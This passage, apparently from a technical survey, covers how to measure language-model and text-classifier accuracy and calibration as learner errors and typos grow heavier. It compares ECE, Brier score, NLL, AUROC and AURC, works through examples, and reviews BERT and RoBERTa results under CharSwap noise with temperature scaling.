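*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) inserts four types of error common among learners of English: wrong or missing determiners (words such as "a" and "the"), wrong prepositions, wrong verb forms and misspellings. These types make up 37% to 43% of the corrections in three collections of learner writing. The proportions within each type also follow learner data. For example, the program makes preposition errors by replacing the preposition in 65% of cases,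 deleting it in 20% and inserting an unnecessary one in 15%. Half of the misspellings are real words with similar spelling, and the other half are non-words with a single typing or spelling error.

They define severity by the result. For a clean text $x$ and its corrupted version $\tilde{x}$, the token error rate is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{d(x, \tilde{x})}{n},$$

where $d$ is the edit distance counted in whole tokens and $n$ is the number of tokens outside the protected parts of the prompt. If the two versions differ in length, $n$ comes from the longer one, so the rate can't exceed 100%. The target levels are 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Learners typically make errors in 10% to 20% of tokens, so the scale extends somewhat beyond normal learner writing in both directions.

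A generator can't simply take $\varepsilon$ as a setting, because each type of error needs a suitable place. Only a preposition can become a wrong preposition, and a text may contain few of them. What the program can control is the fraction of eligible tokens that it changes. Marcuzzi and colleagues find the right fraction by bisection, which means halving the range of possible values again and again. Suppose that 60% of the tokens are eligible for misspelling and that the target is 10%:

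| Step | Fraction of eligible tokens changed | Measured error rate | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 30.0% | lower |
| 2 | 0.250 | 15.0% | lower |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7.5% | higher |
| 4 | 0.188 | 11.3% | lower |
| 5 | 0.156 | 9.4% | stop |

The search ends when the mean error rate over all prompts is within one percentage point of the target. Marcuzzi and colleagues run the search separately for each benchmark, error type and part of the prompt. When all four error types occur together, they split the target among them in the proportions found in learner writing, then tune a common factor in the same way.

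Some target error rates can't be reached. For example, determiner errors in the instructions can't exceed about 28% even if the program changes every eligible token, so Marcuzzi and colleagues leave out the 30% level for that case. A toolkit that reported only the level it was set to would have plotted the point at 30% or higher. Marcuzzi and colleagues also protect the question, the answer options and the required answer format, and they generate all prompts in advance so that every model receives the same text.

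They used the method on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, with five open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. At an error rate of 30%, accuracy was 2.9 to 4.6 points lower than on the clean questions. At 5%, accuracy barely changed, and two of the models scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than on the clean questions.

The one-point tolerance applies to the average over a benchmark, and single prompts can have much higher or lower error rates. It is also fairly wide for low targets, since a target of 5% allows 4% to 6%. A token error rate also counts all errors equally, even though their effects can differ. At the same 30% rate, preposition errors lowered accuracy more than twice as much as determiner errors on sentences where a model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to.

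## What calibration metrics do as accuracy falls towards guessing

Once accuracy has dropped a long way, a rise or fall in ECE with severity doesn't reliably show whether calibration has worsened or improved. ECE can fall while a model becomes useless, and the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model can rise.

### Why ECE can rise, peak and fall

*Beyond ECE* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the ECE formula that makes this easier to see. Let $h_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c_i$ be the model's confidence in it. Then

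$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(h_i - c_i)\Bigr|.$$

The absolute value of a total is never larger than the total of the absolute values. Adding up all the bins before taking the absolute value therefore gives a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \;\ge\; \Bigl|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i - c_i)\Bigr| = |\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}|.$$

ECE equals the overall difference between average confidence and accuracy when every bin errs in the same direction. In the earlier example of 100 news articles, the ECE of 0.13 exceeded the overall difference of 0.11 because one bin was underconfident.

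If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The table shows results for an invented model of this kind that sorts articles into four equally frequent topics.

| Words with a typo | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
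| 40% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rises as long as accuracy falls faster than confidence, peaks where they fall at the same rate, and drops when confidence falls faster. The model has a lower ECE at 60% corruption than at 20%, even though it gets 70% of the articles wrong instead of 30%.

A peak like this is expected if confidence keeps falling. Accuracy can't fall much below the 25% expected from guessing, so its decline has to slow, and after that changes in ECE depend mainly on confidence. If confidence had stayed at 0.66, ECE would have kept rising towards 0.41. ECE at heavy noise is also hard to compare between tasks, because the limit on overconfidence depends on the number of classes. At chance level, a model with $K$ equally frequent classes has a mean confidence between $1/K$ and 1, so its overconfidence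 can't exceed $1-1/K$, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.75 for four.

For an underconfident model, such as the image networks that Hekler and colleagues studied, ECE falls at first as accuracy drops, then rises once accuracy is below confidence. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a nonzero ECE can be a mixture of overconfidence and underconfidence. Plotting accuracy and mean confidence as separate lines next to ECE is easy and removes most of the ambiguity.

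### A model that guesses among four classes

Suppose that the typos are now so heavy that the model is right on 25% of the articles, and that its confidence has no connection with whether it is right. Three such models could make the same guesses with different probabilities:

| Probability on the chosen class | On each other class | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.75 | 1.386 |
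| 60% | 13.3% | 0.35 | 0.913 | 1.639 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.75 | 1.5 | infinite |

In the middle row, a correct guess has a Brier score of $0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.133^2 = 0.213$. A wrong one has $0.6^2 + 0.867^2 + 2 \times 0.133^2 = 1.147$. A quarter of the guesses are correct, so the average is 0.913. For any confidence $c$, with the rest spread evenly, the Brier score of a guesser is

$$1 - \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K}{K-1}\Bigl(c - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)^2.$$

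The last term is the penalty for overconfidence, and it disappears when the predictions are flat.

Many programs avoid the infinite NLL in the bottom row by replacing a probability of 0 with a tiny positive number. With $10^{-7}$ the NLL of the certain guesser is 12.1, and with $10^{-15}$ it is 25.9. Differences in NLL between studies at high severities may therefore come from different choices of that number.

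A model can thus have a perfect ECE and be useless. A low ECE doesn't guarantee a sound decision rule either. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) fine-tuned five language models on eight text classification tasks and estimated how often each relied on shortcuts, such as treating an exclamation mark as a sign of a positive review. They report that the better-calibrated models tended to use more shortcuts. The pattern is rough, with only five models per task, and on question classification BERT had both the most shortcuts and by far the worst ECE. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a classifier with a low ECE on clean text will stay accurate when the words it depends on contain typos.

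Flat predictions are the right response to heavy noise if the typos have destroyed every clue to an article's topic, because stating the class frequencies then gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. But if a person can still read the article, the model has lost information that is still on the page. ECE, the Brier score and NLL are the same in both cases. An evaluator can't distinguish them from the model's output alone and needs to know how well people do on the same texts.

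Flat predictions are safe in either case for the company that files film reviews automatically above 90% confidence. No review reaches the threshold, so human readers get all of them and the model saves them no work.

Noise rarely makes every text unreadable at once. Suppose that at some severity half the articles are still perfectly clear and the other half carry no information. A model could be certain and right on the clear ones and put 25% on each topic for the others. Its accuracy would be 50% plus a quarter of the other 50%, or 62.5%. A different model might choose exactly the same topics but put 62.5% on every choice and 12.5% on each alternative:

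| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on clear articles, 25% on the rest | 62.5% | 0 | 0.375 | 0.693 |
| 62.5% on all articles | 62.5% | 0 | 0.563 | 1.074 |

The two models have the same accuracy and ECE, but only the one whose confidence varies allows the company to file half the articles without checking them. The Brier score and NLL reflect this difference.

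### Separating calibration from resolution

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into three parts. Group the examples for which the model gave the same set of probabilities. Let $p_g$ be the list of probabilities in group $g$, $o_g$ the list of class frequencies actually found there, $n_g$ the number of examples, and $\bar{o}$ the class frequencies in the whole test set. Then

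$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\|p_g - o_g\|^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,\|o_g - \bar{o}\|^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k \bar{o}_k(1-\bar{o}_k)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the decomposition by comparing the model's score with the scores of two other forecasts on the same examples. The recalibrated forecast replaces the probabilities in each group of examples with the class frequencies in that group, and the reference forecast always gives the overall class frequencies. Reliability is the model's score minus the recalibrated score, resolution is the reference score minus the recalibrated score, and uncertainty is the reference score. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the model's score, because the other two scores cancel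 out.

For the four-topic models, the parts are:

| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser, flat predictions | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Guesser, 60% confidence | 0.163 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.913 |
| Guesser, certain | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Half the articles clear, varying confidence | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Half the articles clear, constant confidence | 0 | 0.188 | 0.75 | 0.563 |

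In a corruption suite the original labels stay the same at every severity, and so does uncertainty. Any change in the Brier score between severities therefore comes from reliability, resolution or both. The Brier score can get much worse without any loss of calibration. Take a film review classifier that is perfectly calibrated at every severity and whose confidence equals its accuracy on every review:

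| Accuracy and confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0.199 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| 65% | 0 | 0.045 | 0.455 | 0.647 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

The Brier score rises fivefold and NLL more than threefold because the reviews have become harder to tell apart. An evaluator who read either curve as a measure of calibration would wrongly report a calibration failure.

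*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from the Brier score to proper scores in general, including NLL. For NLL, uncertainty is the entropy of the class frequencies, which is $\ln 4 = 1.386$ for four equally frequent classes. The reliability term adds 0.253 for the guesser with 60% confidence, whose resolution is zero.

Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecast verification, note that statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle but can't improve resolution. If worse reliability accounts for most of the rise in the Brier score at 30% typos, a temperature fitted on text with that typo rate might undo much of the rise. If resolution has fallen, the model needs to get better at reading damaged text.

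Real models rarely give the same list of probabilities twice, so evaluators have to bin them, and the parts then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert explains that binning replaces each forecast with the average of its bin, so the formula splits the score of those averages instead of the score of the original forecasts. His derivation avoids this mismatch by working with differences between scores. The frequencies in the recalibrated forecast are also taken from the same examples used to score it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that this makes the sample decomposition overstate what recalibration could achieve. The effect is worst with many small bins, so resolution near guessing may look positive when it is zero.

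Some evaluators use a simplified Brier score that treats the confidence as a forecast of whether the answer is correct. The uncertainty term is then $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, so it changes with severity. For a model with constant, calibrated confidence, this score rises to 0.25 as accuracy falls to 50%, then drops to 0.188 at 25%. Below 50% accuracy, the score therefore improves as the model gets worse, which doesn't happen with the version summed over classes.

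To account for accuracy when comparing many models, Minderer and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's Brier score or NLL from its error rate, and looked at how far each model lay from the line. This shows which models have better probabilities than their accuracy would suggest, although a straight line only roughly describes the relationship over the whole range from clean text to guessing.

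### The sampling floor of ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test set. If a bin holds 20 answers, each with 80% confidence, the model will get exactly 16 right only some of the time. ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence, so 14 or 18 correct answers would both produce a positive gap, and gaps from different bins add up instead of cancelling.

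The size of this floor depends on accuracy. In a bin of $n$ answers that are each correct with probability $a$, the measured accuracy has a variance of $a(1-a)/n$. The average size of its deviation from $a$ is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation. With $N$ answers in $M$ equally full bins, a calibrated model whose confidence is close to $a$ throughout therefore has an expected ECE of about

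$$\sqrt{\frac{2M}{\pi N}}\;\sqrt{a(1-a)}.$$

The quantity $a(1-a)$ grows from 0.0475 at 95% accuracy to 0.25 at 50%. With 15 bins this gives:

| Accuracy | Expected ECE, 1,000 texts | Expected ECE, 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| 80% | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| 25% | 0.042 | 0.013 |

On 1,000 texts, the measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated model more than doubles as accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, then decreases slightly as accuracy falls further.

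Minderer and colleagues give a more general version for the squared gap in a bin. Its bias is

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C,A]\bigr),$$

where $A$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $C$ is the confidence. A more accurate model has less bias because $A$ varies less and also because its confidence goes along more closely with being right. They showed how much this can matter with a family of image networks after temperature scaling. ECE and error rate lay almost on a straight line, but the number of bins determined whether the line sloped up or down. The same data would have supported the claim that more accurate networks are better calibrated, and the opposite claim.

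A different bias is that ECE tends to underestimate the true calibration error. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* plays this down on the grounds that it compares ECE values and doesn't need their absolute size. That is reasonable if the bias is about the same for everything compared, but the bias varies along a severity axis because accuracy changes from point to point.

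Equal-width bins add to the effect. On clean text, most of a good model's predictions fall into the top bin. If all 1,000 fall there and accuracy is 95%, the floor is only about 0.006. Noise spreads the confidences over more bins, leaving fewer predictions in each, so the floor would rise even if accuracy stayed the same.

Distinguishing calibration error from the floor takes a lot of data. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models with known calibration error and found that the bias grew as the true error approached zero. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 the error had to exceed 10% before they could detect it reliably. They used a root-mean-square version of ECE, so the figures don't carry over exactly to ordinary ECE. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores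 for Classification and Beyond* (2022) derives an approximation in which the expected estimate is at or above the true binned value and falls as the test set grows. Using fewer texts at the higher severities would therefore be enough to raise the estimated ECE there.

An evaluator can calculate the floor for a real test set with a similar simulation. At each severity, the evaluator keeps the model's confidences, marks each answer correct with a probability equal to its confidence, and computes ECE. The average over a few hundred repetitions is the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences. If the measured ECE isn't clearly above this average, it isn't good evidence of miscalibration.

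### Bins and corrected estimators

Binning also has a bias in the other direction, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that binning can only lower the true calibration error, and *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) shows that the error stays the same only if all the errors within each bin are in the same direction. In an ImageNet experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. A single bin gives the lower bound from the start of this section, the difference between accuracy and mean confidence.

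More bins thus reduce the cancellation and raise the sampling floor. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, compared equal-width bins with equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. When they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the ranking of recalibration methods was much more stable with equal-mass bins. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins on all three image datasets they simulated. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that equal-width bins typically give lower ECE values than equal-mass bins.

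Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected sampling error. For a bin with $n_m$ answers, accuracy $a_m$ and mean confidence $c_m$, it replaces the squared gap with

$$(c_m - a_m)^2 - \frac{a_m(1-a_m)}{n_m - 1}.$$

In a bin of 50 answers with a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0051, so about half of the apparent error may be noise. At an accuracy of 0.95, the correction would be only 0.0010. Because the correction contains $a(1-a)$, it removes more where the sampling floor is higher. This makes it suitable for a severity curve. The number of examples required grows with the square root of the number of bins, not in proportion to it. The estimate applies to squared error and can be negative when calibration is good. For ordinary ECE, Kumar and colleagues offer a correction that works well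 in their experiments but has no proof.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins automatically. Their method starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy never decreases from one bin to the next. It assumes that a model's accuracy rises with its confidence. In their test with ten image models, the resulting estimate picked the best recalibration method for seven, compared with three for the usual ECE. Near guessing, if accuracy has no connection with confidence, the bins should soon come out in the wrong order, and half the time the method should stop at a single bin. That would lose little, because a model at chance level is then overconfident or exactly calibrated in every bin.

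*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the floor by splitting the data. It fits a recalibration function on one part and measures how much the function improves the probabilities on the other. A poor recalibration function can only lower the estimate. For absolute error, the function needs to find only whether confidence is too high or too low, not the size of the gap. This is often easy at high severities, where confidence may be too high everywhere. If it is, the calibration error equals mean confidence minus accuracy. This difference can be computed without bins, and its standard error on 1,000 texts is at most about 1.6 points when confidence is nearly constant.

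Evaluators who need an upper limit on the true binned ECE can add a margin to the measured ECE. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a margin of $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ for $n$ texts gives a limit that holds with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, whatever the data look like, provided that the bins were fixed in advance. For 95% certainty, the margin is 0.077 with 1,000 texts and 0.024 with 10,000. No such limit is possible for unbinned ECE without further assumptions.

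Even with these corrections, ECE uses only the probability of the chosen class. Nixon and colleagues trained models on increasingly noisy labels and found that ECE became a worse approximation of the overall calibration error, because the correct class was more often the model's second or third choice. Heavy typos should have a similar effect. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest computing the calibration error separately for each class's probabilities and averaging the results.

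### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A company that sends doubtful cases to a human reader may care more about the order of the confidences than their exact values. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures this order as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the example where half the articles are clear, AUROC is 0.90 for the model with varying confidence and 0.50 for the one with constant confidence.

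AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, as would temperature scaling with two classes. With more classes, temperature scaling can change how some predictions rank by confidence, so AUROC can change too.

Accuracy isn't part of the AUROC formula, but a change in accuracy changes which answers are compared. Errors on clean text may be mostly on ambiguous articles, while many errors on damaged text will be on articles that have lost their key words, which may be easier for the model to recognise as doubtful. AUROC could then rise with severity even though the model has not become better at judging any particular article. But it has to fall as accuracy gets close to chance. If no group of answers does worse than chance, overall accuracy at chance means every group is at chance, so higher confidence can't go with higher accuracy.

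AUROC is undefined when all answers are correct or all are wrong, and it is noisy when either kind is rare. If confidence is unrelated to correctness and there are few ties, its standard error with $n_1$ correct and $n_0$ wrong answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}.$$

When a model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, the standard error of AUROC on 1,000 texts is 0.042 at 95% accuracy, 0.018 at 50% and 0.021 at 25%. AUROC is therefore noisiest on clean text, where accuracy is highest. ECE differs in that the value a perfectly calibrated model would get from sampling error alone is low on clean text.

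The risk-coverage curve is closer to the company's decision. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs where the model's answer is accepted, and selective risk as the average loss on those inputs, which is usually the error rate. Lowering the confidence threshold raises coverage and normally raises the risk. The area under the curve (AURC) is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, so a lower AURC is better.

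AURC depends heavily on accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses random rejection as its baseline. Rejecting answers at random leaves the error rate the same at every coverage, so the AURC equals the overall error rate. A model whose confidence is no better than random gets an AURC of 0.05 at 95% accuracy, which is better than any model can get at 50% accuracy.

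*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) tried to remove this dependence by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering, in which every correct answer comes before every wrong one. With an error rate of $r$ and a large test set, that minimum is about

$$r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

The difference is the excess AURC. For a random ordering it equals $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$, which still changes with accuracy:

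| Accuracy | AURC, perfect order | AURC, random order | Excess AURC, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 80% | 0.021 | 0.20 | 0.179 |
| 50% | 0.153 | 0.50 | 0.347 |
| 25% | 0.403 | 0.75 | 0.347 |

The ordering is equally worthless in all four rows, but its excess AURC is seven times as high at 50% accuracy as at 95%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) reports the same objection from several earlier studies. Dividing the excess by its value for a random order would put every severity on a scale where 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one. In the example with half the articles clear, the model with varying confidence would score 0.12 and the one with constant confidence would score 1. This ratio is undefined if the model's answers are all right or all wrong.

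On nearly clean text, the range of the excess AURC is so small that single mistakes matter. With 1,000 texts, a wrong answer ranked as the most confident adds 0.0075 to the AURC because it counts at every level of coverage, and one mislabelled example is enough to cause this. The increase is 15% of the distance between a perfect and a random order at 95% accuracy, and would be 2% at 25% accuracy.

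The dependence on accuracy isn't always a defect, since users care about errors. Minderer and colleagues compared two image networks in a setting where a wrong answer carries a larger penalty than passing the case on. One had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. This more accurate network had the lower overall penalty as long as it passed on no more than 70% of the cases.

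### Skill against the class frequencies

A skill score compares a model with a simple reference forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general form,

$$\mathrm{SS} = \frac{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{ref}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{ref}}},$$

which is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for the reference and negative for anything worse. The natural reference for a classifier is to state the class frequencies for every text. With the Brier score this reference scores exactly the uncertainty term from Murphy's decomposition, so

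$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\text{uncertainty}} = \frac{\text{resolution} - \text{reliability}}{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The four-class guessers have Brier skill scores of 0 when they assign 25% to each class, −0.22 when they assign 60% to their chosen class, and −1 when they assign it 100%. The corresponding skill scores for NLL are 0, −0.18 and minus infinity.

Zero is a useful mark on a severity curve. Beyond it, the model's errors of calibration outweigh everything it can still tell about the texts, and a user who wants probabilities would do better to ignore it. For two equally frequent classes and a constant confidence $c$, the skill score reaches zero at

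$$c - a = a - 0.5.$$

A model's probabilities score no better than guessing once its overconfidence is as large as the gap between its accuracy and that of guessing. For example, a two-class film review classifier that is 90% confident and 70% accurate scores the same as guessing. At 60% accuracy, it scores worse than guessing if its confidence is above 70%. As accuracy falls towards guessing, the same amount of overconfidence cancels a larger share of the model's advantage over guessing, which an ECE curve doesn't show.

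Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For the Brier skill score, however, a forecaster's gain from misstating the probabilities becomes negligible in large samples. The problem does not arise if the class frequencies come from other data, such as the training set, because the reference is then fixed. Gneiting and Raftery also warn against comparing scores on different sets of cases, since some sets are easier to predict. Using the same texts at every severity avoids this within a suite. If nearly all the texts belong to one class, uncertainty is close to zero and small changes in the Brier score cause large changes in skill. With only one class, the skill score is undefined.

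For a severity curve that falls to the level of guessing, a reasonable minimum to report is accuracy, mean confidence, a skill score, and ECE with its simulated floor. The table shows how each metric changes as severity increases, for a test set with equally frequent classes.

| Metric | Accuracy of 90% or more | Middle range | Close to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Low sampling floor, but small errors need thousands of texts to detect | Sampling floor highest near 50% accuracy | Can be 0 for a useless model; for an overconfident one, about mean confidence minus chance level |
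| Mean confidence minus accuracy | Errors in opposite directions can cancel out | Gives the direction of the error; needs no bins | Equals ECE if every bin is overconfident |
| Brier score | Low if the model is well calibrated | Mixes loss of calibration with loss of resolution | Compare with $1-1/K$, the score of flat predictions |
| NLL | A few confident errors can dominate | Same mixture as the Brier score | Compare with $\ln K$; infinite if a correct class gets probability 0 |
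| AUROC | Noisy because errors are rare; undefined without errors | Least noisy | Tends to 0.5 because little is left to separate |
| AURC | Close to 0 even with worthless confidence | Follows the error rate | Close to the error rate |
| Excess AURC | Narrow range, so single errors matter | Range widens as accuracy falls | High for a random order, though no better order may be achievable |
| Brier skill score | High if the model is well calibrated | Reaches 0 when overconfidence cancels out resolution | 0 for flat predictions, negative for overconfident guessing |

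## Experiments on fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model trained on large amounts of unlabelled text. Engineers add an output layer with one logit per class, then train the network on labelled examples of a single task. The usual starting points, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which turn a whole text into vectors instead of generating a continuation.

Early studies of these models looked at calibration or at graded noise, but not at both. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found BERT and RoBERTa well calibrated on texts like their training data. On harder texts from other sources, their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baseline models. Desai and Durrett varied the source of the texts but not the spelling. The experiments in *CharacterBERT* (2020) kept the source fixed and misspelled up to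 40% of the words in a medical test set. On clean text, BERT's F1 score was less than 1 point below that of a variant that builds word vectors from characters. With 40% of the words misspelled, the gap was about 5 points. F1 measures correct classification and ignores confidence.

*Transferable Post-hoc Calibration on Pretrained Transformers in Noisy Text Classification* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) appears to be the first paper to plot a text classifier's calibration against increasing noise. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: QNLI (deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question), AG-News (sorting news articles into four topics) and Emotion (classifying Twitter messages as anger, fear, joy, love, sadness or surprise). They corrupted each test set with four TextAttack recipes (CharSwap, EDA, WordNet and Embedding) at five strengths, which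 gave twenty noisy versions per task, and computed ECE with ten bins.

### BERT on the Emotion messages

The most detailed results are for BERT on the Emotion dataset with CharSwap typos. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's mean confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

| CharSwap setting | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Mean confidence, recovered |
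|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 93.13% | 0.020 | 0.019 | 95% |
| 10% | 83.53% | 0.099 | 0.096 | 93% |
| 20% | 67.78% | 0.220 | 0.215 | 90% |
| 30% | 51.60% | 0.291 | 0.284 | 81% |
| 40% | 37.25% | 0.321 | 0.313 | 69% |
| 50% | 31.15% | 0.301 | 0.292 | 61% |

If some bins were underconfident, the true mean confidence would be lower than the value in the table. The assumption that none were is weakest for clean text, where the ECE of 0.020 is not far above what sampling error alone would produce. At the higher settings, the ECE is far too large for sampling error to explain.

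Confidence at first falls much more slowly than accuracy. Between clean text and the 20% setting, accuracy falls by 25 points and confidence by about 5, so BERT gets a third of the messages wrong while its average confidence is still around 90%. After that, confidence drops faster. At the last step it falls by about 8 points and accuracy by only 6, so ECE goes down from 0.321 to 0.301 even though the model has not improved. This decrease in ECE is also only about two standard errors for a test set of 4,000 messages, and it comes from one model on one task, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

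An accuracy of 31% is better than random guessing among Emotion's six classes, which would give 17%, but probably worse than always answering "joy", which would give about 35%. In MTEB's *EmotionClassification*, a copy of the dataset in a collection of benchmarks, 704 of the 2,000 validation messages express joy and only 81 express surprise. The test set used by Zhang and colleagues probably combines the original validation and test sets, for which Hugging Face's *Emotion* page lists 2,000 messages each. BERT's accuracy is slightly above 35% at the 40% setting and below it at the 50% setting.

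BERT's answers probably still have some connection with the content of the messages, because guessing each emotion as often as it occurs, without looking at the text, would score lower, at about 24%. Answering "joy" every time would still be more accurate than using BERT.

Whether BERT's probabilities are still worth anything is harder to say, because Zhang and colleagues give no Brier score. ECE does set a limit. With $K$ classes, the reliability term of the Brier score is at least

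$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mathrm{ECE}^2,$$

which is 0.109 at the 50% setting. The class frequencies give an uncertainty term of about 0.76. BERT's resolution would therefore have to exceed 0.109, or 14% of the uncertainty, for its probabilities to beat a plain statement of the class frequencies. That seems unlikely for a model less accurate than a constant answer, though accuracy alone can't rule it out.

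### Why temperature scaling changed almost nothing

Temperature scaling lowered ECE by less than 0.01 at every setting in the table. BERT was already close to calibrated on clean Emotion messages, so the fitted temperature was only 1.03. If a model puts 90% on one emotion and spreads the rest evenly over the other five, dividing the logits by 1.03 lowers its confidence to 89%, which does little to close a gap of 30 points.

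If BERT had the same confidence on every message at a given setting and divided the remaining probability evenly, bringing its confidence down to its accuracy would take a temperature of about 1.3 at 10%, 1.6 at 20%, 1.8 at 30%, 2.2 at 40% and 2.5 at 50%. Real confidences vary from message to message, so these values are approximate, but no single temperature could suit all five settings.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling performs poorly under noise, although their results for the other tasks are more favorable. The next table shows ECE averaged over all four noise types, all five strengths and five runs.

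| Task and model | No correction | Dropout | Temperature scaling | Ensemble temperature scaling | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, BERT | 0.133 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.064 | 1.52 |
| QNLI, RoBERTa | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 1.47 |
| AG-News, BERT | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 1.71 |
| AG-News, RoBERTa | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 1.46 |
| Emotion, BERT | 0.217 | 0.194 | 0.212 | 0.164 | 1.03 |
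| Emotion, RoBERTa | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.224 | 0.177 | 1.17 |
| Average | 0.149 | 0.131 | 0.117 | 0.096 | 1.39 |

(The last column is the temperature from ordinary scaling. Despite its name, ensemble temperature scaling uses only one network. It mixes the probabilities at the fitted temperature with the unscaled ones and with a flat distribution.)

On QNLI and AG-News, ordinary temperature scaling removed 34% to 41% of the calibration error. The models were overconfident on clean text, so their fitted temperatures were about 1.5 or more, and this correction also helped on noisy text. On Emotion, temperature scaling removed 2% of the error for BERT and 8% for RoBERTa. The benefit of a temperature fitted on clean data therefore depends largely on how overconfident the model is on clean text. Overconfidence varies even among emotion classifiers. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*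 (2026), the temperatures fitted to encoders on their own domain averaged 2.1.

Dropout lowered ECE in all six rows, though usually by less than temperature scaling. Zhang and colleagues averaged only five passes per text, so the result may understate dropout's benefit. They did not test ensembles of separately trained networks, the method that performed best on corrupted images, because of the memory that several transformers need.

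### A temperature that rises with the noise

Zhang and colleagues propose to raise the temperature in proportion to how much the model's output has changed:

$$T_{\text{noisy}} = (1 + d)\,T_{\text{clean}},$$

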